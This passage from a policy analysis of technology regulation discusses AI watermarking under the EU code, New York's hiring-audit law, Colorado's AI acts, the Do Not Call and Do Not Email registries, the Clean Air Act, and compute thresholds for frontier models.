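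An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains about 3.1 million colour values, and a program can adjust each one slightly without a viewer noticing. If a detector counted favoured values as it counts favoured tokens, and each value were independent, a share of 50.2 percent would give a *z* of about 7. Neighbouring pixels are not independent, so real schemes do less well, but they still have a much larger sample to work with than a 200-token text provides. An image file can also carry a signed label that records where it came from. A screenshot removes the label, which is one reason the code also requires a hidden mark.

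| | Images | Plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Room for a hidden mark | Millions of colour values | One choice per token, and often no real choice |
| Signed label | Possible, but easy to strip | Impossible, since plain text has nowhere to put it |
| Marks the EU code requires | Usually two | One, above 200 tokens |
| Detector | Public, if the public may see the images | May be limited to verified experts |
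| California's law | Applies | Does not apply |

Article 50 puts both kinds of content under one duty. The words "technically feasible" let the code set a lower standard for text, so companies can comply. Covington's lawyers note that the Commission's draft guidelines treat feasibility as "an objective notion" that does not depend on a company's resources, so a small firm cannot use limited funds as an excuse. But the law firm Faegre Drinker observes that robust marking remains limited, particularly for text. For text, the rule is more a poor fit than an impossible demand. It will identify much of the text people copy unchanged from a chatbot but miss text they deliberately disguise.

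### Models that people run themselves

A watermark in AI-generated text usually comes from the program that picks each token, not from the model's weights, so people who run a downloaded model can easily leave it out. Users of Stable Diffusion, an image generator released for download in 2022, could remove its watermark by disabling one line of code.

Developers can instead train a model so that its weights produce the mark. The first draft of the EU code suggested this for open models in December 2025 (Cooley, *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency and Watermarking Released*, 2025). The human rights organisation WITNESS (2026) urged the drafters to keep the measure, while Maris (2026) of the Open Source Initiative questioned whether marking was feasible for open-source models. The final code only encourages model-level marking. That caution was reasonable, because Chenchen Gu and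 colleagues had found in 2023 that further training on ordinary text removes this kind of mark from language models.

Article 50 covers AI systems and does not explicitly apply to models, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out. A company that builds a public chatbot on a downloaded model must mark the chatbot's output, but a person who runs the same model at home for private purposes does not have to. A professional propagandist would have to label deepfakes and some published text, but is unlikely to comply.

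California goes a little further. From January 2027 it forbids websites that distribute AI systems from knowingly offering any that do not add the required disclosures. This could make generators that leave images unmarked harder to find, but it will not affect copies people have already downloaded.

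## Measuring compliance: audits for discrimination

Checking whether hiring software discriminates takes the records of many applicants, because one rejection shows little about how the software treats a group. In November 2021, four years after it gave up on publishing source code, the New York City Council passed a law that requires employers to have independent auditors check their hiring software for discrimination. Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), call New York the first jurisdiction in the world to require such audits of commercial software.

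### Which employers have to audit

Local Law 144 covers "automated employment decision tools", which use machine learning or similar statistical methods to score, classify or rank people who apply for a job or a promotion. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which collects the law, its rules and official answers to questions, explains that the law applies to jobs based at least part time in a city office and to remote jobs attached to one. The law does not cover software that only searches for people who have not yet applied.

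An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website. For each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, the summary gives the number of applicants, the share selected and a figure called the impact ratio. The employer must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before it uses the tool. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use is a separate violation. The law does not require the employer to act on a bad result, though other laws against discrimination still apply, and it places no duties on the vendor that built the tool.

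The statute applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, narrowed that phrase in its rules. A tool qualifies only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review told employers in 2023 that the law probably covered a tool only if its output was the most important factor or the only one.

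A company that gives a CV score 40 percent of the weight in its hiring decisions, and an interview and a work sample 30 percent each, needs an audit. If it changes the weights to 33 percent for the score, 33 for the interview and 34 for the work sample, it no longer needs one, although the same software is rating the same people.

Employers may also misjudge how much weight they give a tool. If software ranks 1,000 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 50, the ranking alone has eliminated the other 950. The rules probably cover that case, but the recruiter may believe that the ranking is one consideration among several. The employer decides whether the law applies, and applicants cannot see how it decided.

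### Working out the impact ratio

The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 60 of 200 men and 42 of 200 women, the ratio for women is

(42/200) / (60/200) = 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70.

Under the four-fifths rule, American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look for discrimination, though not as proof of it. Local Law 144 uses the same arithmetic but sets no minimum.

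The ratio is unstable when few people apply. If a tool selects 6 of 20 men and 4 of 20 women, the ratio is 0.67, and selecting one more woman raises it to 0.83, above the customary threshold of 0.8. In the larger example, selecting one more woman raises it only from 0.70 to 0.72, and it takes six more to reach 0.80. Chance alone can also lower the ratio. If a tool ignored sex and gave every applicant a one-in-four chance of selection, the ratio would fall below 0.8 in about 65 percent of samples with 20 men and 20 women, and in about 20 percent of samples with 200 of each.

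The auditing firm Holistic AI raised the problem of small samples in January 2023, in one of the comments on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023). The final rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. This is the wrong kind of cutoff, because reliability depends on the number of people in a group, not their share of the total. The city's sample audit has 168 applicants. Four of them are Pacific Islander men, who make up 2.4 percent and so must be included. Three of the four scored above the median, which ties them for the highest rate, and the auditor compares every other group to that rate. In a pool of 100,000 applicants, an auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, which is easily enough to measure.

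This looks like a real technical mistake. In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, employers had left out 20 percent of the ratios on this ground, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

### What the ratio leaves out

For tools that give scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median of all applicants, but employers rarely use the median as their cutoff. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio of the women's share to the men's is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and these are 16 men and 4 women, the ratio of the women's interview rate to the men's is 0.25, but the employer does not have to publish that figure.

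Many applicants also do not state their sex or race, and the city forbids auditors to guess. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, studied all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, and 83 percent lacked this information for some applicants. They calculated how much the gaps could matter. If a tool selected *s* of the *n* applicants known to belong to a group, and *x* applicants are unidentified, the group's true selection rate could lie anywhere in the range

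*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

If 50 people in the larger example had not stated their sex and all of them were women, the rate for women would be between 42/250 and 92/250, or 0.56 to 1.23 times the men's 30 percent.

Gerchick and colleagues applied this to the published audits and found that 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. The worst case is unlikely, since it puts every unidentified person in the same group. When they assumed that the unidentified applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the others, 28 percent could still be below 0.8. Neither figure shows how many ratios actually are below 0.8.

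If an employer has too little data of its own, it may rely on an audit of other employers' applicants or on invented test data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the rules let the auditor decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Some auditors used this freedom badly. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which a random-number function had produced the applicants' scores, so the audits did not measure the hiring tool.

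A tool can have a perfect ratio without predicting who will do the job well. A program that drew names at random would have a ratio close to 1 in a large sample, while a tool that predicted performance accurately could fall below 0.8 if one group had had fewer chances to gain experience. Federal law lets an employer defend a test that excludes more of one group by showing that the test is related to the job, but Local Law 144 does not require such evidence. An auditor could compare scores with the later performance of the people hired, but, as with the training data for CV sorters, nobody would know how the rejected applicants would have done.

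The employer does not have to publish ratios for its human recruiters, so an applicant who reads that a tool has a ratio of 0.75 cannot tell whether a person would have been fairer. The employer also does not have to offer review by a person.

### A search of 391 employers

Wright and colleagues tested whether job seekers could find the information. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers drew the employers at random from a list mostly of firms that hire Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The students did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

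The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had posted both.

These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer without an audit might not use such software, might use it but give it too little weight for the law to apply, or might be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider cannot tell whether a missing document is a violation. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York in order to comply.

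Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. But in a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. Employers have a financial reason to withhold poor results. Fines for breaking Local Law 144 every day for a year would total at most $547,500, while a published ratio of 0.6 could be evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case.

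Gerchick and colleagues later found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of their audits. A single audit can contain more than 20 ratios, and one low ratio is enough to count it, so this result conflicts less with the earlier figure than it appears to. Their sample was also larger and more recent. They found audits for only about 2 percent of the 500 largest American companies. Nearly all of those 500 companies use software to manage job applications, though much of it may fall outside the law's scope.

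### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP relied mainly on complaints, so the auditors telephoned the city's 311 hotline and posed as complainants. The hotline misdirected 75 percent of the test calls. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that it told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

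The Comptroller's staff also rechecked 32 companies that DCWP had reviewed. DCWP had found one problem, but the staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material, including with the auditors' independence and the data they used. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so the comparison does not cover employers that had posted nothing, who may be the larger problem.

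DCWP accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to train staff, check that employers renew their audits each year, interview employers, and watch demonstrations of their tools. It said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to go beyond complaints. It declined to look for violations proactively or to find out why so few people complained. Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that sells audits under the law, so they benefit if employers expect stricter enforcement, but their account of the findings agrees with DLA Piper's.

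Enforcement may have become tougher since. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Sam Levine, DCWP's commissioner for the past ten months, has brought a more aggressive approach from the Federal Trade Commission, along with more money and staff. If his inspectors watch employers use their tools, they could determine whether an employer without an audit needs one, which the students could not.

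Only some of the law's weaknesses come from misunderstanding the technology. Better-informed drafters would have changed the 2 percent cutoff and the use of the median. The narrow definition did more damage, and it was partly the result of industry lobbying, according to research cited by Gerchick and colleagues. Wright and colleagues would have the law cover any system that turns data about applicants into a score or ranking, no matter how the employer says it uses the result. An inspector could check whether a system meets that definition by examining the software.

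### Colorado drops its duty to prevent discrimination

Colorado's 2024 AI Act went further than New York's law. It covered "high-risk" systems in housing, lending, health care and other fields as well as hiring, and it required the companies that built or used them to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it with public reservations and asked the legislature to improve it before its planned start in February 2026. In August 2025 legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026. A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026, according to Scace (2026), *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*.

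The legislature passed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 12 May, and Polis signed it two days later (Digital Policy Alert, *Colorado General Assembly adopted Bill concerning the use of automated decision-making technology*). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but a pending lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay that, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

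| | 2024 Act | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care by builders and users | No new duty, but existing discrimination law applies |
| Assessing the system | Risk-management programme and yearly impact assessments | None |
| After a refusal | Reasons, and a chance to correct data | The software's role within 30 days, and a chance to correct data |
| Review by a person | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

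The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines what it covers better than New York's law does. It applies to any output that is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the result, so it would cover the company that gave a CV score 33 percent of the weight. Builders must tell users about a system's limits and significant updates, and both builders and users must keep records, such as version numbers, for three years. Gerchick and colleagues had struggled to compare New York audits from different years because they did not know whether the software had changed. The act also divides liability for discrimination between builder and user according to fault. Holland & Knight (2026) note that it voids contract terms that shift a company's liability for its own discrimination to the other party.

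No company has to compare how its system treats different groups. A woman who is turned down for a job in 2027 will be able to learn which program scored her and ask for a person to review the decision, but she won't learn how many other women the program rejected unless she sues and obtains the employer's records.

Technical difficulty played some part in this retreat. The 2024 Act required companies to assess the risk of discrimination but specified no measure or threshold. Small employers would have had trouble examining rented models, and many would have lacked data on their applicants' race. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* reports that businesses criticised the assessments and the breadth of the risk-management duties.

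It was still possible to comply with the Act, which required reasonable care rather than a perfect result. Employers in New York had been publishing impact ratios, though crude ones, since 2023. A 2021 Colorado law that SB 26-189 leaves in place still forbids insurers from using algorithms and predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate. If legislators had thought that nobody could check a model for discrimination, they would have had the same reason to repeal that law.

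President Trump singled out the Colorado Act in his executive order of December 2025, arguing that it might force AI models to produce false results. This argument reflects a real trade-off, because if two groups differ in whatever a model predicts, selecting them at equal rates means departing from its predictions. But the Act covered only discrimination that was already unlawful, and did not require equal rates. About nine weeks before the Act was due to start, xAI's lawsuit and the court's order left Colorado unable to enforce it.

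Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the 2024 Act, also sponsored its replacement, and CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* describes broad support from both parties. Drafters who understood the technology better might have specified a test and a minimum sample, which would have answered the complaint about uncertainty, but they would still have faced the same governor, companies and lawsuit. Only the attorney general can enforce the new act, and usually has to give a company 60 days to correct a violation first. The legislature provided $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two fifths of one person's time.

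## What the technically sound rules had in common

New York's hiring law is hard to enforce because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer without an audit is breaking it. Outsiders could tell whether a caller was breaking an American rule on sales calls, at least for the rule's first few years.

### A list for phone calls and a list for email

In 2003 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, opened the National Do Not Call Registry. People add their phone numbers to it, and telemarketers have to take those numbers off their calling lists. By the end of May 2004, people had registered more than 61.5 million numbers and reported about 400,000 violations. In a poll published in February 2004, 92 percent of those who had signed up said they were getting fewer sales calls.

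In December 2003, Congress gave the FTC six months to plan a Do Not Email registry to reduce spam and to explain any concerns about it. The FTC's *National Do Not Email Registry* (2004) advised against building one.

The FTC worried that the list itself would be valuable to spammers. Phone numbers are easy to find. Directories print most of them, and a machine can dial the rest in order, since there are at most ten billion ten-digit numbers. Email addresses have no directory and are harder to guess, because eight letters and digits can form about 2.8 trillion different names at a single provider. A spammer who guesses also produces thousands of undeliverable messages, which lead the provider to block the sender. The FTC estimated that a list of 300 million working addresses would sell for $3 million, at one cent each.

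Keeping the list secret would not have solved this. Suppose marketers had to send their own lists to the FTC, which would remove the registered addresses and send the rest back. A spammer could submit a million guesses, get back 990,000, and know that the 10,000 missing addresses were real. Some companies proposed storing only hashes, scrambled strings that can't be directly turned back into addresses, but a spammer could hash the guesses and compare them in the same way. Others suggested planting secret addresses as alarms. A spammer checking guesses would never come across them, and if someone stole the whole list, the alarm would come too late.

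The FTC also doubted that it could catch anyone who misused the list. Phone companies knew who was calling because they charged the caller, so investigators could use the billing records to trace a call to the right number. When one mail server passes a message to another, it sends its own name, the sender's address and the recipient's address, but only the recipient's address has to be correct. Spammers faked the rest, and many sent their mail through home computers they had infected. One large internet provider collected over 45 million spam messages in 2003 and could link only about 2.6 million to anyone. It gathered enough evidence to sue or warn 91 senders, spending an average of 133 hours on each.

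The FTC rejected a registry of whole domains, such as every address ending in ftc.gov. It would have revealed no individual addresses, but spammers already ignored providers' bans on bulk mail. The FTC also rejected a service that would forward permitted marketing and drop the rest. Spammers would have disguised their messages as personal mail, and if all email had to pass through the service, a breakdown could have stopped all email. The FTC recommended that the industry first adopt a standard for checking which domain a message came from.

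Nobody built the registry, so nobody knows whether it would have increased spam. The FTC's one comparison was Britain, which began to require consent for marketing email in December 2003. Spam there rose from 54.9 to 60.1 percent of email by the following April. That is weak evidence, since the share was already rising and foreign senders could ignore the law. The argument about tracing has better support, because phone callers later learned to avoid being traced too.

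### Calls that investigators could not trace

In 2004 the FTC said Do Not Call had succeeded because most telemarketers were ordinary businesses that wanted to obey the law, and because investigators could find the others. In a footnote, it added that only the most sophisticated telemarketers could falsify the number shown to the recipient without their phone company's help.

Internet calling removed that obstacle. Someone with a computer could now play recorded messages to huge numbers of people for a fraction of a cent per minute and display any number as the caller's. A call might pass through several companies in several countries, and if one of them kept no records, the call could not be traced any further. Complaints about these robocalls rose from about 63,000 a month in late 2009 to nearly 400,000 a month in the 2017 financial year, according to the FTC's *Abusive Robocalls and How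 We Can Stop Them* (2018), although a technical fault inflated the count in two of those months. Complaints rose even though the FTC had tightened the rule in September 2009, banning nearly all recorded sales calls, even to people who had never registered. More than 17,000 telemarketers still consulted the registry in 2017, so legitimate businesses were still making sales calls.

In 2019 Congress required phone companies to do for calls roughly what the FTC had recommended for email. The company where a call begins attaches a digital signature to the caller's number, with a grade of A, B or C based on what it knows about the customer and the customer's right to use that number. The company at the other end checks the signature. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, is still closing gaps in the system. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026)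 notes that the signatures work only on internet-based networks, and proposes stricter grading and cutting off companies that let illegal calls through. The FCC (2025) had already found robocallers getting around the system through internet phone companies with direct access to phone numbers.

Complaints of all kinds fell from 5.0 million in the 2021 financial year to 2.6 million in 2025, according to the FTC's *National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025). Robocall complaints rose again in the last year, however, from 1.1 million to 1.6 million. The FTC credits the overall decline partly to its pursuit of internet phone companies that carried illegal calls. Call-blocking apps probably helped too, and some people may have stopped complaining.

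### The five tests applied

The two registries look alike on the first two tests and differ on the other three. The other rules are less tidy.

| Rule | Can people identify its object? | Does the duty fall on whoever controls it? | Can an outsider check? | Does it survive evasion? | Can the authorities revise it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do Not Call, 2003 | Yes: a listed number | Yes: the seller and its callers | Yes: billing records | Only until internet calling | Yes: the FTC tightened it |
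| Do Not Email, as planned | Yes: a listed address | Yes: the sender | No: senders forge their details | No: spammers would mine the list | Partly: leaked addresses stay leaked |
| Export controls on intrusion software, 2013 | No: ordinary tools share the feature | Yes: the exporter | No: exploits travel by email | Partly: only 41 countries take part | Slowly: the repair took four years |
| EU AI Act draft of 2021, for general-purpose models | No: they have no fixed purpose | No: it fell on the customer | Partly: only the stated purpose is visible | No: a developer could state no purpose | Yes: legislators rewrote it |
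| Publishing source code, New York, 2017 | Partly: much ordinary software might count | Partly: vendors own some of the code | No: the agency may run another version | No: the logic can move into weights | Yes: by city law |
| Right to an explanation, EU | Partly: "automated" needed a court ruling | Partly: one company may score and another refuse | Partly: a regulator or court can | No: the company picks the explanation | Yes: courts can interpret it |
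| Cookie consent, EU | Yes: data stored on a device | Partly: sites, but not browser makers | Partly: storage is visible, later use is not | No: banners steer the answer | Slowly: talks continue |
| Global Privacy Control, California | Yes: one signal | Yes: the site | Mostly: anyone can send the signal and watch the site | Partly: many sites still disobey | Yes: by regulation |
| "True and accurate" output, China, 2023 draft | Yes: a chatbot's answers | Yes: the provider | Yes: one false answer is a breach | No: a chatbot could refuse most questions | Yes: rewritten in three months |
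| Bank of test questions, China, 2024 | Yes: a set of answers | Yes: the provider | Yes: 90 percent must be acceptable | Partly: providers write the questions | Yes: a committee standard |
| Clipper chip, 1993 | Yes: the chip | No: criminals could choose other tools | No: the method was secret | No: PGP was free | No: it was built into hardware |
| Marks in AI-written text, EU, 2026 | Partly: people edit the text | Partly: home users of open models are exempt | Partly: few people can use the detectors | No: rewording removes them | Yes: through the code of practice |
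| Hiring audits, New York, 2021 | Partly: it depends on the score's weight | Partly: the employer, not the vendor | No: a missing audit may be lawful | No: employers can change the weight | Yes: the city writes the detailed rules |

The rules that worked best concern something an outsider can observe, such as a call to a listed number or a site's response to a signal, and put the duty on a company that can change it. Being easy to revise matters less than one might expect. New York City can easily change its hiring rules, but it used that freedom to narrow them.

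None of these rules fully withstood evasion. A regulator probably has to expect evasion to continue, as the FTC and FCC now do with robocalls, and ask whether it can afford to keep up.

Passing these tests does not make a rule good. China's test questions do well on them, but they mostly serve to keep forbidden political content out of chatbots. The "true and accurate" draft also gets four yeses, although no developer could have complied with it and still offered a useful chatbot. The five questions don't cover whether a rule's demands can be met.

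### Cars that nobody could yet build

If that question were a sixth test that every rule had to pass, it would have ruled out the Clean Air Act of 1970, one of the most successful environmental laws in American history. The act required carmakers to cut hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from new cars by 90 percent by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by 90 percent by 1976. MECA's *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, a history from the trade association for makers of emission controls, notes that lawmakers knew the technology to do this did not yet exist.

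Carmakers missed the dates. Congress postponed the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits in 1974 and set weaker interim ones, according to *Milestones In Auto Emissions Control*, an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fact sheet. In 1977 it postponed them again, to 1980 and 1981, and relaxed the nitrogen oxides limit to 1 gram per mile. New cars first met the amended limits in 1981. But the interim limits had already brought catalytic converters into cars in 1975, along with the unleaded petrol they need. Cars on American roads are now 99 percent cleaner than in 1970, according to Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026).

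Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, stresses that the Clean Air Act set emission limits and let the companies choose how to meet them. Engineers could try several designs, and a small Honda met the 1975 limits in government tests in 1972 without a catalytic converter. The EPA could measure exhaust in a laboratory, though this did not prevent all cheating. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software that recognised the test. Researchers had already found the difference between laboratory and road emissions by measuring cars on the road.

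Two other features separate the car limits from the Clipper chip or a demand for error-free data. Chemists already knew that a catalyst could turn carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons into carbon dioxide and water, so the open questions were about durability, fuel and cost. Partial success was also useful, because a car that removed 70 percent of its pollution still made the air cleaner, while a master key for encrypted messages offers no such partial success. If carmakers could not meet the limits, the EPA could also suspend them for one year without anyone repealing the goal, according to Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art*.

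A law that requires engineers to develop new technology needs a result that officials can measure, some scientific reason to expect that engineers can achieve it, and a procedure for missed deadlines. The EU's duty to mark AI-written text meets the last requirement, since it applies only as far as marking is technically feasible. The scientific reason to expect success is weaker, because persistent rewording removes the mark.

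### Impossible or only expensive

Carmakers had said that the limits were impossible. In 1969, before most of the reductions had happened, Chrysler's director of emission control, Charles Heinen, published a paper called "We've done the job—What's next?" The Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970*, part of an advocacy collection of industry warnings, includes General Motors' 1972 claim that the rules could stop production. Cost forecasts can also be too high even when forecasters are honest. The EPA reports that phasing out the main ozone-depleting chemicals cost 30 percent less than predicted in 1990, and that forecasters have often failed to allow for new technology.

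A list of false alarms leaves out the objections that were correct, such as what banks said about error-free training data. A regulator therefore has to check each claim, and can start by asking what exactly prevents compliance. An opponent of the Chinese draft could point to how training works, which applies to every developer, whereas General Motors was describing its own production schedule. Competitors and suppliers are also worth asking because some of them gain if the rule goes ahead, but that means their optimism needs checking too.

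Offering a weaker version of a rule can also show whether its opponents have objections besides feasibility. Industry groups kept opposing California's copyright bill after its sponsor dropped the inventory requirement they had called impossible.

### Cases chosen in hindsight

Failed rules lead to hearings, lawsuits and embarrassment for ministers, so researchers find them easily. Rules that work attract less attention, though the famous Clean Air Act is an exception. A selection of well-known failures can't show how often technology rules fail, or whether sound rules that nobody studied would have passed the same tests. Hindsight also makes it easier to answer "No" under evasion, whereas a careful official in 2003 would have answered "Yes" for Do Not Call.

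The FTC's 2004 analysis is less open to this objection because it was written before the outcome was known. The agency tied the success of the Do Not Call registry to investigators' ability to trace calls, and complaints rose sharply after callers learned to avoid being traced. One correct forecast is weak evidence, though, and calls became cheaper at the same time as they became harder to trace, so the two effects are hard to separate. A better test would have several people independently score draft laws before they pass, then compare the scores with results some years later.

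### Whether general law is enough

*Law Proofing the Future* uses failures of this kind to argue for passing fewer technology laws. According to the article, fraud by a chatbot is still fraud, and the existing law of contracts, injuries and crime can adapt as judges decide cases. A statute written for one technology may lock in an early design, favour the large companies that helped to write it, and be hard to update. The article acknowledges that new laws are sometimes sensible but argues that they should be rare, modest and general.

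Spam enforcement partly supports this. By June 2004 the FTC had brought 62 cases involving spam, mostly under a general ban on deceptive business practices that is much older than email. Investigators had enough laws but could not find the spammers. A Do Not Email registry would have added another offence they could not prosecute.

The Do Not Call registry is a harder case for the general approach. An honest but unwanted sales call takes a minute of someone's evening, and hardly anyone would sue over it even if the law allowed it. The registry gave people an easy way to object, which general law had not. Smog poses the same problem on a larger scale, since a Los Angeles resident could not sue several million drivers. Judges deciding one case at a time also have no easy way to make every phone company adopt the same signature standard.

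General law also depends on victims knowing what happened to them, and a job applicant rejected by a hiring program in Colorado usually does not. That suggests a modest role for technology-specific rules, which is to produce the records and common standards that older laws need. It is a much weaker reason to write new prohibitions, such as an offence of fraud by chatbot.

### Whether expert advice made the difference

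Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give it technical advice, and the office wrote some 750 reports before a new Republican majority stopped its funding in 1995. These cases give limited support to the popular view that its closure explains bad technology laws. Congress passed the Clean Air Act two years before the office existed, and the FTC's inquiry came nine years after it closed. The office published a study of network security in 1994 that covered the Clipper chip, but the administration had already announced the chip. Lack of expertise did not cause the chip's failure, since the NSA had designed it.

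The FTC's inquiry had three advantages. It came before anyone had committed money or reputation to a registry. The agency could demand evidence, and it ordered the seven providers that ran more than half of consumer email accounts to hand over data on spam. It also hired three computer scientists, Edward Felten, Matthew Bishop and Aviel Rubin, to examine the security of the proposals. Their review mattered because ten of the thirteen companies that answered the FTC's request for ideas had offered designs for a registry, and potential contractors alone would mostly have told the agency that the job was feasible.

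Marketing groups also opposed the registry, and estate agents sent more than 6,000 copies of a form letter against it. The FTC's conclusion therefore suited an industry. But Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, said it would tell its 42 million subscribers not to sign up if marketers received the list. The scientists disagreed on some details. Felten, for example, thought a forwarding service could run without disrupting email, but he agreed it would do little about spam.

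The EPA was in a similar position in the 1970s. A 1969 legal settlement had barred carmakers from sharing research on emission controls, which Vinsel says created an information vacuum. The agency did its own assessments and held hearings between 1972 and 1975 to decide whether the companies needed more time. New York's task force on automated decisions also had expert members, but the city would not tell them which systems it used.

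Lawmakers must also be willing to act on good advice. The New York City Council received good advice on source code, and EU governments received it on the browser signal, but neither followed it. After California's governor vetoed a frontier AI bill in 2024, the state asked experts for a report, and legislators had it before they passed another bill.

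## Choosing which models to regulate by training compute

After the 2024 veto, California consulted experts on which AI developers a new law should cover. They found that the most common measure in AI policy was training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Lawmakers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP) and regulate models above a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives three reasons for the measure's popularity. Engineers have fairly authoritative ways to measure training compute, developers can estimate it before building a model, and data centre operators may be able to check the figure.

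A compute threshold also spares small developers. A typical AI chip of 2023 could perform at most about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP on such chips takes about 70 million chip-hours, which costs roughly $140 million at $2 an hour, so a university laboratory could not train one by accident. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can train such models, and only once or twice a year, so the burden on the rest of the industry is low.

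### The thresholds in late 2026

| Rule | Training compute | Other test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Above 10^25 FLOP | The Commission can also designate models | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Above 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Above 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Vetoed |
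| California's SB 53 (2025) | Above 10^26, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025, since amended) | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Illinois has also enacted a law on the most capable models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

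Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that smaller, specialised models could prove as dangerous as expensive ones. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold. He may have minded the threshold less because SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish and report what they do. A California Assembly analysis notes that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures.

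### Estimating a model's compute

For most language models, engineers use a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

For each token in training, a model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of six. Training a model with 2×10^11 parameters on 8×10^12 tokens therefore takes 9.6×10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold of 10^25. If the developer uses 9×10^12 tokens instead, the total is 1.08×10^25 FLOP, and the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk.

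Training a model on 12.5 percent more text is unlikely to make it dangerous, and the difference is smaller than the error regulators allow. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines accept estimates from this formula or from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran, and allow an error of about 30 percent. A developer could therefore honestly report either model as above or below the threshold. Any numerical limit treats some similar cases differently, so it matters more whether models well above the limit are reliably more capable than models well below it.

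DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, suggests that a model below the EU's training-compute threshold can be about as capable as a leading one. It rivalled OpenAI's GPT-4o on many benchmarks, but its training took only about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token, and the formula for estimating training compute multiplies only those by the number of training tokens, in this case 14.8 trillion.

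Regulators also depend on developers for these figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that neither the EU nor the United States set up an independent technical way to check reported compute. A data centre could in principle confirm how many chips a customer rented and for how long, but not which of the customer's models the chips were used to train.

### How capability grows without more training compute

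Better algorithms let developers do more with the same number of operations. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. If that rate continued from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, a developer in December 2026 could match a 10^25 FLOP model from 2023 with about 2×10^23 FLOP.

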